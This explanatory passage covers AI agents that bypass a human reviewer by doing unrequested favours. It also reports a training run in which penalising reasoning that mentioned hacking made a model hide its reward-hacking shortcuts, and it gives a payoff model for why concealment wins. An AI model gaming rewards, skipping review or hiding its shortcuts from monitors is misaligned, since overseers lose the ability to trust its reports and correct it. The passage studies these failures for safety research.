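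Surprisingly, the penalty didn't stop the favours altogether. The owners earned nothing for helping and were penalised for harm, so an owner trying only to maximise its score would do best to refuse, which makes inaction the optimum for favours. The agents probably kept helping because of habits from earlier training that the score in this experiment didn't replace.

Whether feedback is better than a penalty here depends on what the designer wants. Feedback made favours more common, and every favour bypassed the reviewer, so a ban works better if review is essential. In a related test, Choudhury and colleagues told agents to edit only the files that their own tasks required, and the favours stopped. Agents that needed a change were then stuck until the reviewer returned. The comparison of penalty and feedback used only one model, GPT-6-Luna, and the differences between the three lower harm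 rates are small enough that chance could explain them.

### Hiding a shortcut instead of avoiding it

An agent may also keep doing what the designer wanted to prevent while avoiding the penalty. Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it to check whether a model is *reward hacking*, or earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run that acted directly on a model's written reasoning.

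*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 percent, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. In a similar run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the change. The first run was small and did not contribute to any released model,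 so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

A penalty on what a model writes could produce this result, as we can see by comparing the model's options. Suppose that a shortcut earns 1 point, that honest work earns 0.7 on average because it sometimes fails, and that the penalty applies only when the reasoning mentions the shortcut:

shortcut, mentioned = 1 − λ

shortcut, not mentioned = 1

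honest work = 0.7

For any λ above zero, the best policy is to take the shortcut and not mention it. Raising λ doesn't change this, because the penalty applies only to shortcuts the model mentions. Penalizing the shortcut itself could make honest work the better choice, but only if the grader can detect shortcuts without relying on what the model writes about them.
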